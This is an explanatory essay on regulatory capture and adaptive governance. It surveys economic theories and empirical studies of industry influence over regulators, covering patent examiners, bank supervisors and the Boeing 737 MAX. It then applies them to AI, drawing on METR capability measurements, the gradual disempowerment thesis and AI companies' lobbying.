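# Regulatory capture, the weakening of democratic checks under rapid technological change, and the design of adaptive governance

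## What makes public institutions answer to the public?

Public institutions are the bodies that make, apply and enforce rules for a whole population: parliaments, ministries, courts, police forces and regulatory agencies. In a democracy they ought to act for the people who live under those rules. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024) describe democracy as a system in which the people, rather than monarchs or oligarchs, hold political power. They note that people in modern liberal democracies exercise this power mainly by voting for representatives.

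Voters directly make very few of the decisions that shape daily life. Nobody elects the inspector who passes a lift as safe, or the official who sets the permitted dose of a preservative. Voters choose legislators, legislators pass a law, an agency turns the law into detailed rules, and companies follow the rules or break them. The public can lose its influence at any of these steps. Rapid technological change may make this loss more likely, and most of the current argument is about artificial intelligence (AI).

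### Why legislatures delegate

Legislatures usually set the aim in statute (food must be safe, banks must hold enough capital) and leave the details to a regulator, an agency with specialist staff and legal powers to write rules, grant licences, inspect and fine. A legislature has a few hundred generalists to cover everything from fisheries to pensions, and amending a statute can take years. The details are technical and keep changing. The safe level of a chemical, for example, depends on toxicology that most legislators cannot judge and that next year's experiments may overturn. Delegation also appeals to politicians because it lets them pass on the blame for unpopular decisions.

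Agencies are more distant from voters than legislatures are. Voters can remove a legislator but not an agency's chief engineer, and most of them will never hear of the rule that the engineer drafted. The companies it affects certainly will, and theories of regulatory capture start from this imbalance of attention.

A regulator also needs information that only the companies have. It can read published research and run its own tests, but the companies hold the failure logs, the internal test results and the figures on what a safer design would really cost. The law may let the regulator's staff demand documents, but they have to know which documents exist, and some of them need the expertise to understand what they receive. In a specialised field, many people with that expertise have worked for the industry or hope to.

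This dependence is especially clear in advanced AI, where one of the best-known outside examiners has no legal powers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent four researchers to spend 11 weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic kept the right to redact any non-public information from the result. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence the team had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know roughly how much is missing. Anthropic said it removed the material because it could help other developers move faster, which may well be true, but outsiders cannot check this without seeing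 the material.

According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), AI companies decide whether groups such as METR get access, and one person who co-wrote the assessment declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR told the magazine that it takes no money from AI companies, and it has since changed its policy so that such an offer would require recusal. A state regulator could compel companies to provide some of what METR has to request, but it would still recruit from the same small pool of experts and start out knowing less than the companies it regulates.

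### Explicit and implicit checks

Some controls on power are formal, explicit checks, such as votes, court cases and legislative inquiries. Every few years, for example, a government must face an election in which voters can dismiss it without giving a reason.

An implicit check needs no procedure. It exists because the powerful need people's cooperation as workers, taxpayers, soldiers or officials. When train drivers strike, the transport minister negotiates because the trains have stopped, not because a judge has ordered it. Citizens' leverage is the disruption they can cause by refusing to cooperate. It works even in years without strikes, since a minister who expects a strike will often avoid provoking one.

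*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes deliberate acts, such as voting and consumer choice, from the influence people have simply because economies and states run on their labour and thought. It classes strikes as deliberate acts, along with boycotts. This reasonably describes what strikers intend, but a strike hurts only where somebody needs the work. If trains already drove themselves, train drivers could still march through the capital, but the minister could wait for the protest to end because the trains would keep running.

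The economy still depends heavily on human work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that payments for labour have taken around 60% of US economic output for over a century. They think people underrate the implicit check this dependence places on institutions, because nobody has ever lived without it. Their thesis of gradual disempowerment is that AI could remove this check step by step, with no sudden takeover.

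Formal checks, such as courts and elections, and people's power to withhold their labour support each other. A court ruling against a ministry takes effect because clerks, police officers and bank staff act on it, and a legal right to strike makes it easier for workers to withhold their labour. But the two checks protect different people. Pensioners can vote but have little labour to withhold, while a foreign nurse may be unable to vote but work in a hospital that cannot open without her. Losing either check therefore leaves some people without protection, even if the other survives.

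### Captured, bypassed, no longer needed

An institution can stop serving the public in several ways that look similar from the outside. One way to tell them apart is to imagine honest, competent people taking it over and ask what would change.

| Failure | What happens | If honest, able people took over |
|---|---|---|
| Captured institution | It decides, but for the industry | Decisions change, and results with them |
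| Bypassed institution | It works, but others make the decisions that matter | Decisions may improve; results hardly move |
| Institution no longer needed | The powerful can ignore it at little cost | Decisions are sound, and nobody has to obey them |

Bypass is harder to picture than capture, the familiar failure of the three, but *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes well how AI might cause it. Agentic systems are AI programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. A few companies and a few models will probably dominate the market, at least at first, so a handful of developers may in effect make choices that millions of people used to make separately. If a US president takes more risks than the public likes, voters can remove the president and other elected bodies can intervene. But nobody votes on how much risk a popular AI model takes on its users' behalf,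 and outsiders may struggle to find out what it did or why.

An invented case shows all three failures together. A port town has an elected harbour commission that sets safety rules for the docks. Nine hundred dockers work there, and taxes on their wages pay for most of the town's services. One company runs the terminal.

The company installs automated cranes and asks for a higher speed limit. Only the company holds the records of near misses, so the commission relies on the company's summary of them. The commission's one engineer would also like a job at the terminal. Over five years the commission grants every request for more speed and rejects every request from the dockers for wider walkways. The company has captured the commission, which still holds real hearings and issues binding rulings but always decides in the company's favor.

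Then the company leases scheduling software from a supplier abroad. The software determines, minute by minute, which ship waits, how close the cranes pass to one another and when people may cross the yard. Voters, angry about accidents, elect a new commission with no ties to the company, and it cuts the speed limit. Accidents barely fall, because most now result from how the software routes cranes and people rather than from speed. The new commissioners are diligent and independent, but their legal powers date from when people drove the cranes and do not cover a supplier's settings.

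A few years later, forty people run the port. The town lives on a fixed rent from the terminal because few wages are left to tax. The commission finally wins authority over the software and orders a shutdown for repairs, but the company keeps loading. The town council does not send the police because it needs the rent. Nine hundred dockers could once have closed the port within an hour, but the forty who remain work on short contracts, and remote operators could replace them by the evening.

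Each stage helped bring about the next. The captured commission approved the cranes without asking who would be accountable for the software that might one day run them, and the software then eliminated the jobs that gave the dockers their leverage. The order could differ. A council that already depended on rent might appoint only commissioners whom the company liked, in which case lost leverage would lead to capture. The slide was also not inevitable. A court might have enforced the shutdown, and a council with other income might have risked it. The case shows that remedies for one stage work poorly at another. A strict rule on conflicts of interest would have helped in the first five years but done nothing at the end.

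### How fast AI is moving

Adaptive governance means designing rules and institutions to be revised as conditions change. Its main instrument is adaptive regulation, in which rule-makers state in advance what officials will observe, what finding will trigger a change and who may make that change. In the port, a clause might have reopened the commission's powers once software controlled a set share of crane movements, though the company would then have known exactly when to start lobbying.

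How much anyone needs such clauses depends on how far technology outpaces the law, which is known as the pacing problem. For AI, the best-known measure of speed is METR's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and other METR researchers (2025) put it at around 50 minutes for the leading models of early 2025 and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster from 2024. METR (2026) found the same doubling time after refitting the series with newer models and a larger set of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, gives a more recent estimate of four months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success of AI agents on the company's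 own two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. METR's best guess was that models at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on easily measured tasks, and Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times.

Whether the horizon doubles every four months or every seven makes a large difference to officials writing rules. If a detailed rule takes two years to write, the horizon grows about elevenfold in that time at the slower rate and 64-fold at the faster one.

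The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated it to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, but this possible bias remains untested. According to a May 2026 notice on METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

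AI progress can also be uneven even when time horizons double at a steady rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

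The larger doubt is whether the tasks represent real work. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a program can score, and METR cautions that most jobs are messier. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities kept growing exponentially, as Newsroom America reported. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

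In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the companies' own records to calculate that AI reaches 80% success on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the second figure after an adjustment in AI's favour. Extrapolations from benchmarks imply tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. His 80% threshold is stricter than the 50% in METR's headline numbers, so his minutes are not directly comparable with METR's hours, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss. It casts more doubt on the estimated task lengths than on the upward trend, since OpenAI's success rate on the longer tasks doubled in seven months.

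Naam could make this argument about OpenAI because it published its success rates month by month, but he could not make it about Anthropic. For now, a regulator who wanted to tie a legal duty to the pace of research at Anthropic would have to take METR's twofold estimate largely on trust.

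## How does an industry come to steer its regulator, and how can that be proved?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, through its own action, consistently directs rules or their enforcement away from the public interest and towards its own. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) gives a similar definition. Capture does not require bribery. Honest officials may side with companies because nobody else turns up to argue, because only the companies have the data, because the officials hope to work for them one day, or because they have come to see the world as the companies' managers do.

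### Who bothers to organise

Suppose a rule costs 100 million people $5 each and gives four firms $100 million each. The people lose $500 million and the firms gain $400 million, so society is $100 million worse off. Well-informed voters would reject the rule in a referendum by an enormous margin, but few rules go to a referendum.

A citizen who spent an evening reading the draft and writing to her representative would give up time worth more than the $5 she has at stake. Even if she could raise the chance of defeating the rule by ten percentage points, her expected gain would be 50 cents. A ten-point change is worth $10 million to each firm, enough to hire many lawyers.

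The citizens could pool their money for a $20 million campaign, which would cost them 20 cents each and might save them $5 each. But if the campaign succeeds, each citizen saves the $5 whether or not she paid, so she does best by letting the others pay. The economist Mancur Olson made this "free rider" problem famous in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). The four firms are also tempted to free ride, but any one of them stands to gain enough to fund the campaign alone, and in a group of four everybody knows who has not paid.

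The economist George Stigler claimed in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". He took from Olson the conclusion that small groups of producers organise more successfully than consumers, according to ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. Most people now associate the idea of "regulatory capture" with Stigler's article, but it never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in their chapter *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

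Stigler attributed the result to how elections work. Citizens vote rarely, and each vote has to cover every issue at once. A legislator who refused favours to ten large industries would face ten well-funded efforts to replace him, and he could not offset them with the votes of everyone who mildly dislikes oil quotas, farm subsidies or unnecessary navy shipyards.

Stigler also explained why industries often ask for rules instead of cash. A cash subsidy attracts newcomers, who then share it. US oil import quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, although by his figures $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. But existing refiners did not have to share the quotas with new ones. For the same reason, he expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry to its market. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines,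 had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

His best statistical evidence concerned trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railways by 1930. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, weight limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railway journeys were longer (which made trucks less of a threat) and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A similar analysis of occupational licensing gave weaker results, with more than half of its estimates statistically insignificant. This was thin evidence for a claim about what happens "as a rule", and another essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming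 first among the article's five core weaknesses.

### How much the industry gets

Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) showed why a regulator who cares only about political support would keep prices below the monopoly level. If firms always beat consumers, we would expect a captured regulator to let them charge the full monopoly price.

In his model, the regulator chooses a price p to maximise support, M(p, π), where π is the industry's profit. Consumers resent paying more, so support falls as the price rises, and M_p (the change in M for a small rise in p) is negative. Producers reward the regulator, so support grows with profit, and M_π is positive. Profit depends on the price and the industry's costs c, so π = f(p, c).

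A small price rise therefore changes support in two ways. It loses some directly from consumers, M_p, and it gains some from producers, which equals the extra profit f_p multiplied by the support that each unit of profit brings, M_π. At the best price for the regulator, the loss and the gain cancel out:

M_p + M_π f_p = 0

Since M_p is negative, M_π f_p must be positive, and so f_p must be positive too. Profit must therefore still be rising with the price at the level the regulator chooses. At the monopoly price, profit has stopped rising (f_p = 0), because a monopolist raises the price until a further increase would add no profit. Just below that price, an increase would annoy consumers and bring the industry almost nothing, so the regulator sets a price lower than the monopolist would.

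The competitive price lies at the other end, where firms only cover their costs. A small increase from there brings the industry a lot of new profit, and the regulator will allow it as long as the producers' gratitude outweighs the consumers' anger. It does when producers notice and reward a dollar of gain more than consumers notice and punish a dollar of loss. The equation alone does not guarantee this, but Olson's argument would lead one to expect it.

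In an invented example of this trade-off, customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p dollars, and each unit costs $20 to make. Competition would bring the price down to $20, and a monopolist would charge $60. The regulator treats each dollar of profit as worth some multiple of a dollar of consumers' losses.

| Weight on $1 of profit | Price | Industry's profit | Consumers' loss compared with competition |
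|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | $0 | $0 |
| 1.5 | $40 | $1,200 | $1,400 |
| 2 | $47 | $1,422 | $1,778 |
| Only profit counts | $60 | $1,600 | $2,400 |

With a weight of 1.5, the price rises only halfway from the competitive to the monopoly level, yet the industry makes three-quarters of the monopoly profit. A regulator can therefore give an industry most of what it wants and still appear to have compromised, which makes capture hard to recognise from the price alone.

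Peltzman's model also suggests that regulation is most likely to appear in industries that would otherwise be either monopolies or highly competitive, because in both some group has a good reason to ask for it. Consumers gain most from regulation in the would-be monopolies, and producers gain most in the industries that would otherwise be highly competitive, such as trucking.

Half a century later, Peltzman offers a less absolute version of Stigler's thesis, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still protect large firms from small ones. An established company can afford the high cost of proving a new drug safe and effective more easily than a start-up can. The US banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but the cost of complying led many small banks to leave the business.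 Large firms may benefit from such rules without having asked for them.

### The regulator has to ask the company

The regulator in Peltzman's model knows the industry's costs, but most real regulators have to ask the industry for them. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole built a theory of capture on this gap in knowledge. Their paper *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1991) models a legislature, an agency that works for it and a firm that knows its own costs.

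Suppose a service costs a firm either $80 million or $100 million to provide, and only the firm knows which. If the legislature cannot do without the service, it has to offer $100 million, so a firm with low costs keeps $20 million that the public did not need to pay. The legislature sets up an agency to find out the real cost. Sometimes the agency finds proof that it is $80 million, and sometimes it finds nothing.

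When the agency does find proof, the firm would offer it favours or future jobs worth up to $20 million to keep quiet. The agency can do so safely because it often does find nothing. In this model, the agency can hide evidence but cannot invent it, and the firm's influence consists entirely of getting the agency to hide it.

The legislature can respond by paying the agency more for a finding than the firm would pay for silence. It can also reimburse the firm's actual costs more closely, so that a low-cost firm gains less by hiding how low its costs are. Both responses cost the public money. A firm that gets its costs back has little reason to cut them, so the public pays for the possibility of capture even if every official turns out to be honest.

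Companies can also overwhelm a regulator with information. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who calls this "information capture". US agencies must consider every submission on a proposed rule, so an industry can send in more technical material than the staff can digest or a consumer group with two employees can reply to.

### Future jobs and shared views

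The revolving door is the movement of people between a regulator or legislature and the industry it oversees. Economists mostly explain its influence by self-interest. An official who wants a better-paid job at a bank has a reason not to annoy banks. Such moves are common, and according to Kwak, 148 former employees of US financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and the middle of 2010.

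The prospect of a job in industry does not always encourage leniency. An agency lawyer might impress future employers by winning hard cases against them, since a company facing enforcement wants a defence lawyer who knows how the agency litigates. Whether leniency or toughness improves a regulator's job prospects depends on what the industry is hiring for, and may well differ between agencies.

Kwak focuses on how the revolving door affects regulators who never think about their next job. He calls influence through shared but unstated assumptions "cultural capture". He argues that regulators more readily adopt the positions of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status and people they know socially. For example, a bank's lawyer may have gone to the same law school as a regulator, earn several times as much and have children who go to school with the regulator's.

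The psychological evidence comes from outside regulation. In one experiment, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had formed the platoons at random. In another, people offered more money to players whom the experimenters had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were almost arbitrary. It seems reasonable to expect a similar effect in a meeting about capital requirements, but these experiments cannot show how large it would be for a trained official applying a statute.

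Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by staff setting up the new US consumer finance agency. A bank executive introduced himself to a man he took for one of the visitors. The man replied, "No, I'm one of you," although he worked for the government agency that supervised the bank.

Before that year, no federal bank regulator had consumer protection as its main task, so few people became bank regulators to protect consumers. Kwak contrasts this with the Environmental Protection Agency, which attracts people who already care about the environment. An agency's purpose thus affects who applies to work there and whom they are likely to identify with.

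A dispute from 2003 shows how hard it is to tell these channels apart. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervised national banks, proposed rules that would free those banks from many state laws. It received more than 2,700 comments. Excluding form letters, most opposed the plan, including a majority in nearly every category of sender, but the OCC did not change its position on the central point. Its officials may have wanted jobs at banks, absorbed the bankers' view, or sincerely concluded that one national rulebook would make credit cheaper. All three explanations predict the same decision. Kwak concedes that cultural capture will usually be impossible to prove, because people nearly always also have a respectable argument for what they believe.

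### What would count as proof

Accusations of capture multiplied after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and Carpenter and Moss complain that hardly any came with solid evidence. They ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

- what the public interest was, in terms specific enough that someone could show the account to be wrong;
- that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
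- that the industry acted with the intention of moving it, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Under this test, a motive is not enough, since every industry has one. A benefit to the industry is not enough either, because officials can help companies by mistake, by coincidence or as a side effect of a good rule. In the port town described earlier, the harbour commission's one-sided rulings would establish the shift, but an accuser would still need evidence such as a misleading safety summary or a hint from the company to the commission's engineer about a job.

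Some famous evidence of capture does not meet the standard. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national railway regulator, because it could become "of great use to the railroads". Scholars and senators have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but as Carpenter and Moss point out, it proves only that a lawyer with a stake in the matter expected the commission to become friendly. They think the old Civil Aeronautics Board probably comes closest to meeting the full standard in the United States, though even there they find the airlines' own role hard to prove.

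Kwak applies the same standard to the bank regulators and does not conclude that they were captured. He argues that a reasonable decision can lead to a terrible outcome, and that before the crisis people could plausibly claim that deregulation would make credit cheaper and more widely available. He makes exceptions for some agencies that failed to enforce their own rules. One of them let a failing bank backdate an injection of money to look better capitalised than it was, which is hard to defend on any theory of the public interest.

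Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. It is weak when the industry has reduced a rule's benefit but the public is still better off with it than without it. It is strong when the public would do better with no rule, or with a completely new rule and agency.

Weak capture can cost the public more than strong capture. The rule in the example of the four firms leaves society $100 million worse off than no rule at all, so it would be a case of strong capture if the firms had engineered it. Suppose instead that a safety rule would have been worth $900 million to the public, but companies lobbied until it was worth only $300 million. That capture is weak because the rule is still better than none, yet it cost the public $600 million. Repealing the first rule would save $100 million, while repealing the second would lose the remaining $300 million.

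The direction of capture matters too. Stigler worried about industries that obtain rules to keep competitors out. In corrosive capture, firms get rules weakened, delayed or left unenforced. Carpenter and Moss believe that much of the recent concern, perhaps most of it, is about this kind. Deregulation would remove what is left of a rule that industry has already weakened, so even strong corrosive capture may call for replacing the regulator rather than abolishing it. In their conclusion to the volume, Moss and Carpenter write that most regulatory systems, and perhaps all, are weakly captured, and that they suspect strong capture is far less common. These are informed guesses, since nobody has counted how many systems are captured weakly or strongly.

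### Three attempts to measure it

Patent examiners are useful to researchers because they make many similar decisions and often go on to work for firms whose applications they handle. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked decisions by US Patent and Trademark Office examiners to the examiners' later careers. The data covered over 1 million patent decisions, according to Marginal Revolution's *Revolving Door Patent Examiners* (2018). Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them and were also more lenient towards other prospective employers.

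The patents in question claimed broader rights and later received fewer citations, which suggests lower quality. This counts against the possibility that firms simply recruit examiners from fields in which the firms are strong and deserve more patents. The leniency was also greatest in years when firms were actively hiring examiners and smaller in recessions, as one would expect if examiners had jobs in mind.

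This is good evidence of a shift away from the public interest, if the public interest lies in granting patents only for real inventions. It does not show that the firms arranged it. They may hire former examiners simply for their skill at getting patents approved. An examiner can work out what a future employer would like without the firm ever mentioning a job. Carpenter and Moss insist on industry intent, which would exclude such a case, even though the public ends up with the same bad patents.

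Lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office, according to *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012). An earlier estimate, in the same researchers' 2010 column *"Revolving Door" Lobbyists*, was 20%, or $177,000 a year. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been more senior. These lobbyists claim to sell knowledge of policy and procedure, but if that were mainly what clients paid for, their revenue should not depend much on whether the senator is still in office.

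Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) reports that clients also paid less after a small group of senators left unexpectedly, so the drop probably isn't just the result of senators retiring because their influence was already fading. Clients evidently pay for access to a particular senator. But they still pay about three-quarters as much after the senator has gone, so they may also be paying for expertise and other contacts. The study measures only what clients pay, and some of them may have got no more than a meeting.

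The cleanest comparison comes from banking. Many state-chartered US banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, which take turns examining the bank on a preset schedule. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and colleagues used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014). Because both supervisors examine the same bank under the same rules, at times neither chooses, a difference between their ratings is more likely to reflect the supervisors than the bank.

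Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Under federal examination, banks also reported worse assets and held more capital. Where state supervisors were more lenient than federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid government aid.

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether self-interest, including the revolving door, explained the state supervisors' leniency, and found no support for it. State supervisors seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and to some extent they had fewer resources. A state official who goes easy on the only lender in a struggling county may be protecting jobs. The finding therefore shows costly leniency that resembles capture by local banks, but capture can't be inferred from leniency alone, without evidence that bankers brought it about.

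### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft certification provides a detailed record of what a company did, which the three studies lack. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve each new airliner design, but it cannot employ enough specialists to check everything itself, so the law allows it to authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve much of the work on its behalf. Many of the people who judged whether the 737 MAX met the FAA's requirements were Boeing employees.

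Boeing had added software, called MCAS, that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. During development, Boeing's engineers made MCAS much more powerful than early safety documents had described, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. False sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

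The US House transportation committee reconstructed the history in a September 2020 report. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off the price of each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew older 737s. A Boeing technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. In a 2021 settlement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what training pilots needed. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him.

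The evidence of motive and action is much stronger here than in any of the statistical studies, though "capture" may not be the right word for all of it. Officials who do not know about a change have not taken the company's side, and deceiving the training group resembles defrauding a regulator more than controlling one. But the House committee also described cases in which FAA managers who knew what the dispute was about overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, including one about protecting the MAX's rudder cables. If such decisions formed a pattern, they fit the definition of corrosive capture well.

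Delegation made both failures easier. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best, and a company engineer can competently check a valve or a wiring diagram. But the danger of MCAS came from the combination of its greater power, its reliance on one sensor and the pilots' ignorance of it. Someone outside Boeing needed to see all three together, and the FAA had delegated so much of the detailed work that too few of its staff could.

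### Too many accusations, or too few?

Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose capture far too readily. They worry that someone who believes every regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees has little reason to repair one and some reason to abolish it. An industry that says its regulator is hopelessly captured may be seeking the deregulation it already wanted.

They accept that their own test may miss real cases. I suspect this matters more than they allow.

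The evidence of intent is usually in the company's own files, which outsiders rarely see without a court order or a public inquiry. Investigators read Boeing's internal messages because two aircraft had crashed. When a weakened rule causes slow or scattered harm, nobody may ever investigate, so the proven cases will tend to be disasters. A scholar who claims that an agency was captured should meet the full standard of proof, but a legislature can reasonably act on less when deciding whether officials must wait a year before joining a company they regulated.

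Contact with industry also brings knowledge that regulators need. In introducing the patent study, Marginal Revolution says that government should be able to recruit talented people from the private sector, and that companies understandably want staff who know how government works. An agency that refused to hire anyone from industry would reduce one source of bias but lose much of that knowledge.

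The balance probably differs between agencies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) contrasts the patent office, where the evidence is consistent with capture, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, where researchers have worried more about division heads absorbing the industry's culture. A waiting period before officials can take industry jobs might help with the patent examiners' incentives, but it would do little about officials who already share the industry's outlook.

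The bank study suggests a way to detect leniency without knowing anyone's motives. Two supervisors with different employers examined the same banks under the same rules, and comparing their ratings revealed a problem that neither set would have shown alone.

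## How far do AI companies shape the rules that bind them?

US supervisors have examined banks for more than a century, so researchers had plenty of ratings to compare. AI companies have no such record, because few binding rules on advanced AI exist and officials have barely begun to enforce them. Researchers studying the companies' influence must mostly ask insiders or read the news.

### Seventeen interviews and a hundred articles

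*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task). Each interviewee saw a list of ways an industry can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI.

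| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Meet, brief and dine with officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund research or lend it computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold data, or release only the flattering part | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' deference to experts and famous executives | 7 |
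| Media capture | Pay for content and co-host media events | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |

A former congressional staffer explained how companies can set the agenda without lying. They like to argue about technical details, which they know far more about than officials do. The staffer compared this to disputing a military strategy with generals who produce all the statistics.

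These numbers show which channels experts worry about but not which ones work, because an expert may know that a legislator went to a company's dinner without knowing how the legislator would have voted had there been no dinner. The sample was small and not random, the list may have prompted some answers, and the interviews took place in early 2024, before most of the laws now in dispute. Most interviewees did not believe the industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many disliked how much influence it had.

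Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are much more alarmed and want policymakers to treat the matter as an emergency. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to bribery, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most frequent included efforts to shape public debate, such as hyping the technology or playing down its risks, and ways of evading the law. Evasion most often meant disregarding existing laws (17%) or misinterpreting them (14%), mainly over antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour.

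Much of this is misconduct rather than capture. A company that trains a model on pirated books may be breaking copyright law, but that does not make the copyright office serve the company's interests.

The choice of articles also greatly affected the results. Researchers had shared 25 of them in a private discussion forum, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. The coding also involved a lot of judgment. Two people read each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 they chose no mechanism in common, though they later settled their differences by discussion.

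Neither study can show how often capture succeeds, and Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure its extent. Suppose companies tried 200 times to weaken a rule and succeeded ten times. Newspapers might cover 30 of these attempts, and a researcher coding the articles would find 30 instances of lobbying whether they included all ten successes or none. To calculate a success rate, researchers would need to count the unreported attempts too, and estimate what officials would have done without the lobbying.

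### Strict rules to keep rivals out, or weak rules for everyone?

People who accuse AI companies of capture often mean opposite things. Some believe the leading developers want strict rules because smaller rivals could not afford to comply and because the rules might restrict open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. This is Stigler's theory applied to AI, and critics call such a rule a "moat". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how capture can happen without companies planning it, because legislators in a hurry to act turn to the dominant companies for expertise.

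Others accuse the companies of diluting and delaying rules, which would be corrosive capture.

If the leading AI companies wanted rules that keep out competitors, we would expect them to ask for licences or for costly duties on companies of every size. We would also expect small companies to object and open models to face extra restrictions. If the leading companies wanted weak rules, we would expect them to oppose bills, seek exemptions and later start dates, and offer voluntary pledges in place of binding rules.

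The best-known evidence that large AI companies seek rules to shield them from smaller competitors is a Senate hearing in May 2023, at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a new agency to license the most capable models. But the main US laws since then do not appear to provide such a shield. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so start-ups below that threshold are exempt from them. A federal draft from June 2026 used the same threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The EU's AI Act also exempts many open models from some of its requirements.

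*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, yet it finds that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules that would shield them from competitors. It also raises the concern that other groups might pressure such a regulator, such as teachers, doctors and lawyers whose work AI threatens. Only three interviewees in the study by Wei and colleagues mentioned market competition, and one of them thought that paperwork was hardly a barrier when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

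A subtler competitive advantage is harder to rule out. The former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to spend money catching up. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, first published one in 2023, so the law cost it little and would cost a large competitor with weaker practices more. But if those practices protect the public, the law serves the public interest as well as Anthropic's and is not capture.

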